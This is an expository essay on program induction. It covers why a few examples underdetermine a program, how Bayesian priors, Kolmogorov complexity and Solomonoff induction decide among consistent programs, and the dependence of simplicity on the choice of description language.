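# Choosing among programs that fit a few examples by simplicity or human-likeness

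## Why a few examples cannot settle which program is right

Program induction is the task of working out a program from a few examples of what it does. Computer scientists build systems that do this, psychologists study how people do it, and much of machine learning is the same task with more data. A program here is any exact rule that gives an output for every input, and it need not be computer code. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, counts the notation of arithmetic as a small programming language that can be used to calculate a tip but not to find the smallest number in a list. Two programs compute the same function if they give the same output for every input, even if they are written differently, as "double n" and "add n to itself" are.

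An example is an input paired with its output. Solar-Lezama imagines a user who wants the factorial function, which multiplies together all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and who gives the computer only one example, in which 6 goes to 720. But "multiply by 120", "add 714" and "always answer 720" also turn 6 into 720. For the input 5, the factorial gives 120, while the other rules give 600, 719 and 720. All four are consistent programs, meaning that they reproduce every example seen so far. The target is the program that produced the examples and determines the outputs for new inputs, which here is the factorial. The other three are alternative rules, which reproduce the examples but differ from the target on some new input.

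Solar-Lezama separates the problem of finding a program that matches the examples from the problem of knowing whether it is the one the user wanted. Faster computers and better search help with the first problem but do little for the second.

A second example (5 goes to 120) would rule out all three alternatives above, but others would take their place. However many examples the user gives, there will always be infinitely many programs that fit them all and disagree about other inputs, as *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) states at the outset. This is easier to picture in a case small enough to count.

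### Eight functions out of 256

*Learning From Data* (Abu-Mostafa, 2012) includes a homework problem about functions that take a string of three binary digits and output 0 or 1. There are eight possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. The student sees five examples: 000 gives 0, 001 gives 1, 010 gives 1, 011 gives 0, and 100 gives 1.

Each example halves the list of candidates, from 256 to 128 and so on down to 8. Three inputs remain unseen. Lin, in *Machine Learning Foundations*, a lecture course at National Taiwan University, writes out all eight survivors, here with 0 and 1 in place of Lin's symbols:

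| Unseen input | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 | f6 | f7 | f8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every row has four 0s and four 1s. Some of the columns are easy to put into words. f1 returns 1 when exactly one digit is 1, f2 returns 1 when the number of 1s is odd, and f8 returns 1 when the first digit is 1 or exactly one of the other two is. Most people would probably think of f1 or f2 first, which differ only at 111.

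Abu-Mostafa scores each guess about the three unseen inputs against all eight possible targets. For each target, a guess earns one point per input on which the two match. Every guess totals 12 points, including the odd-number rule and its exact opposite, because any guess matches one target on all three inputs, three targets on two, three on one, and one on none.

The surviving functions would tie whichever five examples we had seen. Flipping a surviving function's output at one unseen input gives another function that still fits all the examples. The survivors therefore form pairs that differ only at that input, so exactly half of them output 1 there. A sixth example would leave four functions, which would split two to two on each of the last two inputs. When all 256 functions are allowed and none is preferred, the examples give no evidence about the output for any unseen input.

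The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. *Limitations*, a section of the AI textbook at artint.info, describes a function of m binary inputs as a string of 2ᵐ bits. Each example fixes one bit and leaves the rest free. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 bits, so a thousand examples leave more than a million undetermined. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this kind of counting. *Limitations* concludes that learning needs something besides data. It also notes that people and machines do learn, so the functions they encounter can't all be equally likely.

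### 1, 2, 4, 8, 16

The problem is easy to miss because nobody treats all functions alike in ordinary life. Asked to continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, nearly everyone will say 32. They take the rule to be doubling, and asking for more evidence seems absurd.

Straight lines joining every pair of n points on a circle divide the inside into regions. If no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. The count doubles with each added point so far, but six points give 31 regions, not 32. Edsger Dijkstra's note *A solution designed by A. Blokhuis* uses this example to warn against "Poor Man's Induction".

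Su's *Misleading Sequence* gives the number of regions for n points as the sum of the first five entries in the row of Pascal's triangle for the power n − 1. The whole row adds up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the doubling rule. The two rules agree up to five points because the row has at most five entries. For six points the row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and the region count leaves out the last 1. For seven points it leaves out the final 6 and 1, and gives 57 where doubling gives 64.

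The sixth number could also be something other than 31 or 32. MathWorld gives the region count as a polynomial, (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24. Suppose we add the term c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)/120, which is zero for the first five values of n and equals c at the sixth. The new polynomial still produces 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, but continues with 31 + c, for any c. With c = 1, the sixth number is 32, which matches doubling, but the seventh is 63 instead of 64. A learner who took 32 as confirmation of doubling could therefore still be wrong about the next number.

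Mathematicians often meet this problem. *The Strong Law of Small Numbers* (Guy, 1988) collects 35 patterns that appear in the first few cases, some of which later fail. Its joking "law" is that there aren't enough small numbers to go round, so many different rules have to share the same few opening values.

### What the examples do, and what the prior does

Bayes' rule makes the division of labour exact. It tells a learner how to revise the probability of each hypothesis in the light of data. For a candidate program h and a set of examples d it reads:

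$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

P(h) is the prior, the weight the learner gives program h before seeing any examples. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the examples d if h is the target. P(h | d) is the posterior, the weight the learner gives h after seeing the examples. The sum in the denominator only makes the posteriors add up to one.

The likelihood of an exact program is 1 if it reproduces all the examples and 0 if it gets any of them wrong, assuming that the examples contain no errors and that the choice of inputs did not depend on the target. The learner therefore rules out the inconsistent programs and divides each remaining prior weight by the sum of the remaining weights. This doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining programs. A learner who thought doubling was a hundred times as likely as the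 region count before seeing the first number still thinks so after the fifth.

In the three-digit case, suppose a learner gives f1 ("exactly one") and f2 ("an odd number") ten units of weight each, and every other function one unit. The functions that fit the five examples then have 26 units in total. At 101, the functions that answer 0 have 22 of those units, so the learner predicts 0 with a probability of about 85%. At 111, the weight splits 13 to 13, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. The equal prior gave even odds on every unseen input. The examples are the same in both cases, so the added confidence about 101 comes entirely from the new prior.

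A learner's inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes it favour some hypotheses over others. In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, the psychologist Griffiths expresses this bias as a prior and interprets the prior as a description of the world the learner expects to meet. The bias can be inborn, but it can also come from experience in other areas or from a limit such as a small working memory.

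A learner can have a prior preference even when it seems to have none. Griffiths fitted noisy points from a quadratic curve with a straight line, a quadratic, and an eighth-degree polynomial. The eighth-degree curve passed closest to the points, but with ten points per sample its predictions varied widely from one sample to the next. Giving equal weight to every eighth-degree polynomial amounts to expecting very complicated curves, and the true curve was only quadratic. With a hundred points, most of this variation disappeared. A learner restricted to straight lines would stay wrong however much data it saw, because it gave the true curve a prior weight of zero, which no data can raise. A program with even a small prior weight can still win once the examples have eliminated its rivals.

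How fast that happens depends on the examples. In the three-digit case, asking about 111 separates the two favourites. If the answer is 1, f2 holds 10 of the remaining 13 units. Asking about 101 would most likely rule out neither. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* presents an algorithm that takes its prior from a language model and asks the user about the inputs expected to be most informative. The number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the target's prior weight, so a one-in-a-million target needs about twice as many as a one-in-a-thousand target. On a benchmark called CodeARC, the method was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than a language model alone and used up to 10.5 fewer examples. The guarantee of finding the target holds only if no rival group of programs outweighs it under the prior.

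### Two meanings of "probably correct"

"This program is probably correct" can mean either that the program is probably the target or that it will probably get the next case right. A learner can be justified in making one of these claims without the other.

Lecture notes from the University of Auckland give an example with three hypotheses, whose posterior probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first classifies a new case as positive and the other two classify it as negative, so the case is negative with a probability of 0.6 even though the most probable hypothesis classifies it as positive. To predict well, a learner should weight the prediction of every surviving hypothesis by its posterior probability instead of using only the most probable one. Similarly, the three-digit learner above was about 85% sure of the answer at 101, although neither f1 nor f2 had more than a 38% chance of being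 the target.

A program can also predict very well even if it is certainly wrong. If it differs from the target on one input in a million, few users will notice. Much of learning theory aims only for rules that are "probably approximately correct". Lin gives the standard guarantee, Hoeffding's inequality, for a single rule fixed in advance and N examples drawn at random. The chance that the rule's error rate on the examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²N). With ε = 0.1, this bound falls below 5% only at 185 examples. With five examples it is larger than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

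Picking the rule after seeing the examples weakens the guarantee further. Lin compares this to a class of 150 students who each flip a fair coin five times. The chance that at least one student gets five heads is over 99%, even though that student's coin is no different from the others. Similarly, if someone searches through thousands of programs for one that fits five examples, the program they find may fit only by chance.

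The prior also matters for predicting how often a program will succeed. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) examines what three passed tests imply about a program's true success rate. In its sample of 700 symbolic programs (ordinary code) and 700 prompt programs (instructions for a language model), most of the symbolic programs were either perfect or completely wrong, while many of the prompt programs fell somewhere in between. Three passes therefore support different conclusions about the two kinds of program. In one idealised extreme, every program is either perfect or useless, so a single pass proves a program perfect. In the other, every success rate is equally likely beforehand, and a program that has passed three tests has only an 80% chance of passing a fourth.

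### A fact about the world, or what somebody had in mind

The word "target" is also ambiguous. It can mean a regularity in the world or the program a person had in mind when giving the examples. The number of regions in a circle with six points is 31, whatever anyone expected or wanted. But in Solar-Lezama's example, "multiply by 120" is wrong because the user meant the factorial.

Lin quotes a popular puzzle of the second sort. If (5, 3, 2) gives 151022, what does (7, 2, 5) give? The puzzle's designer multiplied the first number by the second (15), multiplied the first by the third (10), then added the two products and subtracted the second number (22). The same steps give 143547 for (7, 2, 5). But always subtracting 3 in the last step fits the example equally well and gives 143546. Lin concludes that there is no correct answer, which is right for the example taken by itself. A reader who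 wants the designer's answer has to guess at the designer's habits, because the numbers alone don't determine it.

The same examples can call for different priors, depending on where they come from. If the terms 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 appear on a school quiz, the teacher is most likely thinking of doubling, and the next term is 32. If they are the maximum numbers of regions made by joining points on a circle with straight lines, the next term is 31. A good prior matches what people tend to mean when the goal is to recover an intended program, and the kinds of process that actually occur in the world when the goal is to find a regularity there.

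In practice, the choice among programs that fit the examples depends mostly on three preferences. The simplicity preference favours the program with the smallest description length, which is the number of bits needed to write it in a given language. The human-concept preference favours the program built from concepts that people find natural, such as "odd" or "double". The third preference is for a mind-positing explanation, which attributes the examples to an agent with human-like goals and beliefs, such as a teacher who wrote down five numbers to see whether the class would spot the doubling.

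## Simplicity as program length, and its dependence on the language

To apply the simplicity preference, a learner first has to choose a language in which to write the programs.

Take the two rules that fit 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, doubling and the number of regions in a circle. Suppose we write them in a small formula language with room for 32 symbols: the digits, n, brackets, the signs of arithmetic, a mark for the end of a formula, and some spares. Picking one symbol out of 32 takes five bits. Doubling is 2^n/2, which has five symbols and so takes 25 bits. The region polynomial has 26 symbols in the form given earlier, but rearranging it as (((n−6)n+23)n−18)n/24+1 brings it down to 23 symbols, or 115 bits. (The end mark adds another five bits to each formula, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

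The two versions of the polynomial compute the same function but have different description lengths. To give the function itself a single number, we take the length of the shortest program that computes it. This is its Kolmogorov complexity, named after the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, one of three people who arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. In symbols:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

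Here x is the object being described, encoded as a string of bits, and |p| is the length of program p. U is a universal machine, a computer that can simulate every other computer. Ordinary programming languages such as Python can do this, but the formula language can't because it has no way to repeat a step. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a description language. A very short Python program can output a million zeros, but a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself.

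### From bits to odds

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff turned program lengths into a prior. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^−L, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The weights mustn't add up to more than one, so no complete program may be the beginning of a longer one. Otherwise there could be 2^L programs of every length L, and the programs of each length would have a total weight of one. In the formula language, the end mark ensures that no program begins a longer one.

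A 30-bit program therefore has 2^−30/2^−40 = 2^10, or 1,024, times the prior weight of a 40-bit program. If both programs reproduce all the examples, the examples don't change this ratio. Doubling is 90 bits shorter than the region polynomial, so the odds in its favour are 2^90 to 1, or more than 10^27 to 1. A learner with this prior would reject 31 as the next number about as firmly as most people do.

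Solomonoff's method doesn't pick the shortest program and discard the rest. It adds up the weights of all the programs whose output begins with the data x, counting each program only up to the point where it has printed x:

$$M_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M_U(x1)/M_U(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to slightly less than one, which rescaling fixes. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that the sum builds in two assumptions: a string is more probable if its programs are shorter, and also if it has more of them. Long programs still add little to the sum. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard result for programs that print exactly x and stop: the probability that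 x came from a program at least k bits longer than the shortest one is at most a constant times 2^−k.

### What a change of language can do

All these numbers depend on U. The usual defence is the invariance theorem. For any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c$$

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) gives the proof in a few lines, using an interpreter. Because U is universal, an interpreter written in U can run any program written in V. Putting this interpreter in front of a V program gives a U program with the same output. This adds only the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. An interpreter for U, written in V, gives the other half of the inequality, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

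For probabilities, the additive constant becomes a multiplicative one. M_U(x) and M_V(x) can differ by a large factor, but the limit on that factor is the same for every x. If x is a file of several million bits and the interpreter takes a few thousand bits, the choice of language hardly affects the file's complexity. The physicist Markus Müller, in *Law without law* (2017), describes how researchers use results like this to justify picking an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything relative to it.

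With a handful of examples, though, the competing programs are often short, and c can be as large as the programs themselves. Suppose c is 10. Changing the language can then lengthen the 30-bit program to 40 bits and shorten the 40-bit program to 30. Each length changes by c, so the difference between them changes by 2c, and the odds go from 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first program to 1,024 to 1 against it. A c of 10 is very optimistic, because an entire interpreter would have to fit in ten bits, which is barely more than one typed character.

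Adding even one symbol to the language can reverse the odds. Suppose we use a spare place in the formula language for R, meaning "the number of regions for". The region count is now Rn, which takes ten bits, while doubling still takes 25. The odds were more than 10^27 to 1 in favor of doubling, and are now 32,768 to 1 in favor of the region count. They changed without our seeing a sixth number, only because we added a symbol that someone who worked on circles every day might find handy.

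Müller's earlier paper, *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how extreme the effect can be. It compares a natural-looking computer, U_nice, with a rigged one, U_bad, which runs any program for U_nice if we type a 1 in front of it. U_bad is therefore universal, though each of these programs is one bit longer on it, and inputs that begin with 0 are free for other uses. We could make U_bad print a particular string of a million random bits when the input is the single digit 0. That string would then have a prior probability of at least one half. The invariance theorem still holds, but the interpreter that runs U_bad's programs on U_nice has to contain the whole string, so c is about a million.

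### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about ordinary words in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), before anyone had defined Kolmogorov complexity. He invented two colour words, "grue" and "bleen", whose meaning depends on whether someone examines an object before some future time t. The first two rows below define these words, and the last two use them to define green and blue.

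| Word | Applies to things examined before t if they are | Applies to all other things if they are |
|---|---|---|
| grue | green | blue |
| bleen | blue | green |
| green | grue | bleen |
| blue | bleen | grue |

All emeralds could be grue without any of them changing colour. The ones people examine before t would be green, and the others would be blue all along. The page *Goodman's original definition of grue* explains this with quotations from the book.

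Every emerald examined so far was green, and because t is still in the future, every one was also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well. They make different predictions about the first emerald examined after t.

The grue hypothesis is more complicated than the green one in a language that takes green and blue as basic, where "grue" is a contrived word with a date hidden in it. There, the grue hypothesis has to be written as "all emeralds are green if examined before t and otherwise blue". In a language that takes grue and bleen as basic, it is just "all emeralds are grue". The green hypothesis has to be written as "all emeralds are grue if examined before t and otherwise bleen", so "green" now has the hidden date. If the extra clause takes ten bits in each language, the simplicity preference favours green by 1,024 to 1 in the first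 and grue by 1,024 to 1 in the second, which is the reversal in the example with c = 10.

Neth translates the puzzle into strings of bits. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, and one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever takes six. Someone who prefers the shorter program would therefore expect another zero after seeing ten. The string that switches to ones has the shorter program on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different basic operations, so the same preference can lead someone to expect a one.

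Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's symmetry is too fragile to threaten induction in general. The definitions of green and grue mirror each other perfectly, but we ordinarily know other facts that distinguish the two, and a theory of induction can use them. We could restore the symmetry by rewriting all of science in terms like grue, but then the two versions of science might be different notations for the same facts, like two sets of coordinates for the same space.

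This seems right as a reply to someone who thinks that no method could tell green from grue, but it is less useful to a learner who has only a few examples and a bit count. The facts that break the symmetry (for example, that a stone's colour depends on its chemistry and not on when somebody looks at it) come from earlier learning. Goodman's own solution also relied on past experience, since it favoured words that people had already used in many successful predictions.

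### Waiting for more data

Defenders of Solomonoff's prior have three main replies to the dependence on language. The most common is that the effect of the language fades as data accumulate. If U and V are both universal, M_U(x) is never less than some fixed fraction of M_V(x), and vice versa, so anything with positive probability under one prior also has positive probability under the other. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the predictions of two priors related in this way converge, with probability one, as both are updated on more of the same data. Neth adds that the predictions of each Solomonoff prior also converge, with probability one, to the best possible predictions for any sequence that a computable process generates.

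Agreement in the long run can take a lot of data. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), bounds the number of wrong predictions on a deterministic sequence by the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. But if the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows roughly 1,000 extra errors, and a learner with five examples will never make that many predictions. Neth accepts for the sake of argument that agreement in the long run is worth having, but notes that it gives no reason to expect green over grue after any finite number of emeralds.

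The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) points out that if we choose two machines and then look at longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per bit between the machines shrinks to zero. But if we start with a particular sequence, as a learner with a few examples does, and then choose the machines, the ratio between the probabilities they give it "can be literally anything".

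Even for two machines fixed in advance, the invariance theorem guarantees only that the t-th roots of the probabilities they assign to any sequence converge as its length t grows. It doesn't guarantee that their predictions agree. Suppose one prior always gives a sequence 1,024 times the probability that the other does. After five bits, the fifth root of that ratio is 4. After a thousand bits, the thousandth root is about 1.007, but the ratio is still 1,024. Sterkenburg also notes that for every pair of Solomonoff predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, which allows exceptions with a total probability of zero.

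There may be no invariance for a learner that also acts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a Solomonoff-style prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. It shows that an unlucky choice of machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. An agent that sees only the results of its own actions may never run the experiment that would correct its prior.

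One could also restrict the theory to claims that don't depend on the machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) defends a theory based on algorithmic probability this way, counting only claims that hold for every universal machine as the theory's predictions. This is consistent, but it rules out specific odds such as 1,024 to 1, because every numerical probability then holds only up to an unknown constant factor.

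### Looking for a natural machine, or doing without one

The second reply is that nobody would use U_bad or a gruesome machine, so we should consider only natural machines. But it is hard to define "natural" without assuming the answer. One proposal is to allow only machines for which a fixed reference machine has a short interpreter. Leike objects in his thesis that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

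Müller tried to avoid having a reference machine, reasoning that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. If universal computers repeatedly imitated one another at random, the process might settle into a stable pattern in which U_bad hardly ever appears. Each computer could then be weighted by the share of time the process spends on it, and the weighted average over computers would give a probability that didn't depend on any particular one. Müller proved that no such stable pattern exists for the set of all computers, although restricting the set can remove some of the dependence on the reference machine.

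Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter suggest a more modest step in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). They show that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines as strings. They think it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is, though they don't claim this solves the problem. Eray Özkural's *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the machine, so that a message's complexity is the volume of the smallest physical device that could compute it. This would remove the arbitrary choice, but simplicity would then depend on physical facts that a learner would first have to discover.

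The third reply, which was Solomonoff's view, is that subjectivity is a desirable and necessary part of the theory. According to Özkural, Solomonoff once found an objective universal machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information. On this view, the machine encodes what the learner already knows, and giving a useful operation a short name records past experience. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise treats the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

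With few examples, choosing the language therefore means choosing part of the prior. As with any prior, the best language for recovering an intended program may not be the best for finding a regularity in the world.

### Neth's dilemma

Another problem with Solomonoff's prior is that no computer can calculate it, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few hundred more bits, we could make it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. But the extended program is far shorter than a million bits and prints that string, so the string's complexity must be below a million bits, which is a contradiction.

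A computer can still look for upper limits on the length of the shortest program that prints x, by running many programs for a fixed time and keeping the shortest one that prints x. With more time it may find a shorter one, but it can't in general tell whether a shorter program that is still running will print x. Defenders of Solomonoff's prior reply that it is an ideal, and that real learners should approximate it as well as their resources allow.

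Neth argues that this reply conflicts with the appeal to convergence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Solomonoff priors for different machines disagree, and defenders appeal to convergence to make the disagreement harmless.
2. None of these priors is computable, and defenders appeal to computable approximations to make the method usable.
3. An approximation that a person or a computer can use has to be a computable probability distribution.
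4. Every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some sequence that a program can generate.
5. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will converge.

So a defender can have priors that are sure to converge but that nobody can use, or usable priors that may disagree forever.

The fourth premise comes from Hilary Putnam, who proved it in 1963. Given any computable prior, his proof builds a sequence that the prior fails to predict. The next bit is 1 whenever the prior gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The sequence is computable because the prior is, but the prior never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half. The probability it gives the first n bits is the product of these probabilities, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. Neth's example is the prior under which every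 bit is a fair coin flip. Putnam's method then produces only zeros, and after a billion of them this prior still gives the next zero a probability of one half. Another computable prior could give all zeros a high probability from the start, so the two priors' predictions for this sequence would never converge.

For the fifth premise, Neth draws on a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another gives zero probability, the first prior must also give positive probability to polarisation, where shared evidence moves the two priors towards the greatest possible disagreement.

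A defender could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but they would all rule out some computable pattern in advance, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to rule out none. A defender could also say that the learner really believes the uncomputable prior and uses the approximation only to work out those beliefs. Neth agrees that this would escape the dilemma if it were possible, but doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior, since whatever it represents and acts on is presumably computable. This is the least secure part of the argument, because it depends on what it takes for an agent to have a prior, which Neth leaves open.

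The dilemma shows only that convergence of the ideal priors doesn't guarantee that the approximations people use won't diverge. It doesn't show that any two of them will.

### Every prior favours short programs in some language

Muhlstein concludes more generally that no notion of simplicity is privileged. Muhlstein defines a description language as any computable way of matching descriptions to sequences. If we swap the descriptions of finitely many hypotheses, the matching is still computable, so the result is also a description language. We can therefore put any finite set of hypotheses in any order of simplicity. The same is true after any finite amount of data, because we can swap the descriptions of the hypotheses that still fit the data.

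Muhlstein uses a symmetry argument to show that program length can't choose the language in which we measure it. Measured in language D, every other language needs an interpreter and D needs none, so D looks simplest. But the same is true of any other language A when we measure in A. Muhlstein thinks something else does choose the language, namely the sense of simplicity that people inherit from evolution, culture and science. All three have been shaped by a great deal of contact with the world, so this sense may be a good guide even though it isn't a first principle.

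Sterkenburg reaches a similar view by starting from prior probabilities and deriving description lengths. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^−L, so conversely a hypothesis with prior probability P can get a description of about −log₂P bits. Any prior therefore counts as a preference for short descriptions in some language. For example, a learner who gives the region count a prior probability of one half is treating it as a one-bit program.

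The advice to approximate Solomonoff's ideal has the same weakness. Sterkenburg shows that for any prediction method a computer can run, we can pick a universal machine and a time limit that make the method an approximation of Solomonoff's. A learner can't prefer the simplest program until someone has fixed the language. That person should fix it before seeing the examples, because afterwards they can always find a language that makes their favourite program that fits the examples the shortest.

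## Whether a shorter program is more likely to be correct

Some reasons for preferring a short program, such as that it is easier to read, check and run, have nothing to do with whether it is correct. *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (Strevens, 2009) lists five claims made about simple hypotheses: they are harder to fit to arbitrary data, easier to refute, better to accept, more likely to be true, and better as explanations. A hypothesis can have some of these properties without the others. For example, it can be easy to refute and also false. Occam's razor, the traditional advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits, therefore needs a separate argument if it is supposed to lead to the truth.

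### Few short programs, so few lucky fits

One argument relies on counting:

1. There are few short programs.
2. A wrong program seldom fits many examples by luck.
3. So if a short program fits many examples, it is probably correct, or nearly so.

The number of tests has to be large enough relative to the number of possible programs. There are up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) programs of 30 bits. If each were wrong on half of all inputs, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of passing five random tests, so about 34 million would pass by luck. With 1,000 tests, the chance that even one would pass is negligible.

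Anselm Blumer and three colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem in 1987, and *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* states it for any prior. The learner first gives each program f a weight p(f), so that the weights add up to at most one. It then sees N examples, with inputs that come independently from the same source as the future inputs. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every program that fits all the examples satisfies

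$$\text{error}(f) \le \frac{\ln(1/p(f)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where error(f) is the chance that f gets a new input wrong.

A program with error rate e fits N examples with probability (1 − e)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−eN). If e is above the limit in the formula, this is less than δp(f). Adding up these probabilities for all such programs gives at most δ, because the weights p(f) add up to at most one. So the probability that some program fits the examples but has an error rate above its own limit is at most δ.

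The table applies this to the formulas for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, with p = 2⁻ᴸ for a program of L bits and δ = 0.05. The lengths include the five-bit end mark. The last row uses the version of the language with the extra symbol R for the number of regions.

| Program | Length | Limit on error after 5 examples | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 30 bits | none | 24% | 2.4% |
| Region count, as a polynomial | 120 bits | none | 86% | 8.6% |
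| Region count, as Rn | 15 bits | none | 13% | 1.3% |

For the 30-bit program, the formula gives an error limit of 4.76 after five examples, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. The limit first drops below 1 with 24 examples.

The second and third rows are the same function, but one limit is above doubling's and the other is below it. Both are valid if the learner chose the language beforehand, because the theorem uses a program's weight p, not its length. Someone could give a million-bit program a weight of one half before collecting 1,000 examples. If the program fits them all, the limit on its error is 0.37%, which is much lower than doubling's. The limit is therefore lower for programs given more weight in advance, and 2⁻ᴸ is only one way of assigning those weights.

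*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a related bound that allows for mistakes on the examples. In the paper's scenario, someone chooses the best of 100 million equally weighted models by testing them on 20,000 examples. With a probability above 99%, the chosen model's true error rate is less than 3.4 percentage points above the measured one. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the models either.

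Shortness can still be useful as evidence that a program wasn't tailored to the examples. People usually find a program after seeing the examples, so it is hard to know whether they tailored it to fit. If the program is short in a language that existed beforehand, they had little room to do so. In contrast, a program that simply lists the outputs needs at least one bit per example, even if each output is only a 0 or a 1. The limit on its error rate therefore never falls below ln 2, or about 69%, which is worse than guessing.

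But a formula can look short and still be easy to tailor to the examples. Strevens discusses the family of curves y = a sin bx, which has only two adjustable numbers but can fit almost any set of points. Measuring length in bits partly deals with this, because fitting more points requires a value of b with more digits, which add to the length.

The bound is only an upper limit on a program's error, so a higher bound for a longer program isn't evidence that the longer program is worse. It also applies only when the examples and the new inputs are random samples from the same source. The first five terms of a sequence aren't a random sample of its terms, so the bound wouldn't apply to the sixth term even if five examples were enough.

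### The weights have to run out

Another argument for favoring shorter programs is that any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually give long programs very little weight. The weights must add up to at most one, so infinitely many programs can't all have the same positive weight, and at most 1,000 can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more. Every program longer than the longest of these has a smaller weight. The same is true for any other positive threshold. The discussion under the forum post *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* covers this argument and several objections to it.

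The argument shows only that weights must eventually become tiny as programs get longer, which implies almost nothing about any two particular programs. A learner could give the 120-bit polynomial a weight of one half and the doubling program a weight of one in a billion, and very long programs would still have tiny weights. There are more than 10³⁶ strings of 120 bits, and at most a million of them can have a weight of one in a million or more, but the argument doesn't determine which ones. One participant also suggests taking infinitely many pairs of programs and swapping the weights within each pair. If the shorter program in each pair had the larger weight, the longer one now has it, and the result is still a valid prior because the total weight hasn't changed.

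The argument also fails for a finite set of programs. Another participant imagined a finite universe that couldn't run programs above a certain length. A prior could give all the remaining programs equal weight, or even favour the longest, and Solomonoff's method would still work. Someone replied that Occam's razor wouldn't apply in such a universe. The first participant found it absurd for a rule of everyday thinking to depend on whether space is discrete at the smallest scale. This objection seems right, especially since a real learner has limited memory and can use only finitely many programs in any universe.

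A better counting argument applies to the finite case. Suppose a machine reads strings of 100 bits and ignores whatever comes after the end of a program. A 30-bit program is at the start of 2⁷⁰ of these strings, and a 40-bit program is at the start of 2⁶⁰. If all the strings are equally likely, the machine runs the 30-bit program 1,024 times as often as the 40-bit one. This is the same ratio as in Solomonoff's prior, although the argument doesn't assume a preference for short programs.

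However, here we gave equal weight to strings. When we gave equal weight to functions in the three-digit example, we found no preference. So we would need a reason to weight strings equally instead, such as evidence that real processes work like a machine that runs random strings.

### Solomonoff's guarantee

Solomonoff's predictor eventually makes the best possible predictions for any sequence that a computable process generates. It also favours simple sequences, so some researchers have taken its success as a justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, reconstructs their argument as follows:

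1. Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity, in the sense of short descriptions.
2. Solomonoff's predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. So predictors with this preference for simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

This would support the razor if the preference for simplicity were what made the predictors reliable. Sterkenburg argues that it isn't, and the proof of reliability shows why. Take any list of possible sources S, give each a positive weight W(S), and predict with their weighted average:

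$$P(x) = \sum_{S} W(S)\,S(x) \;\ge\; W(S^*)\,S^*(x)$$

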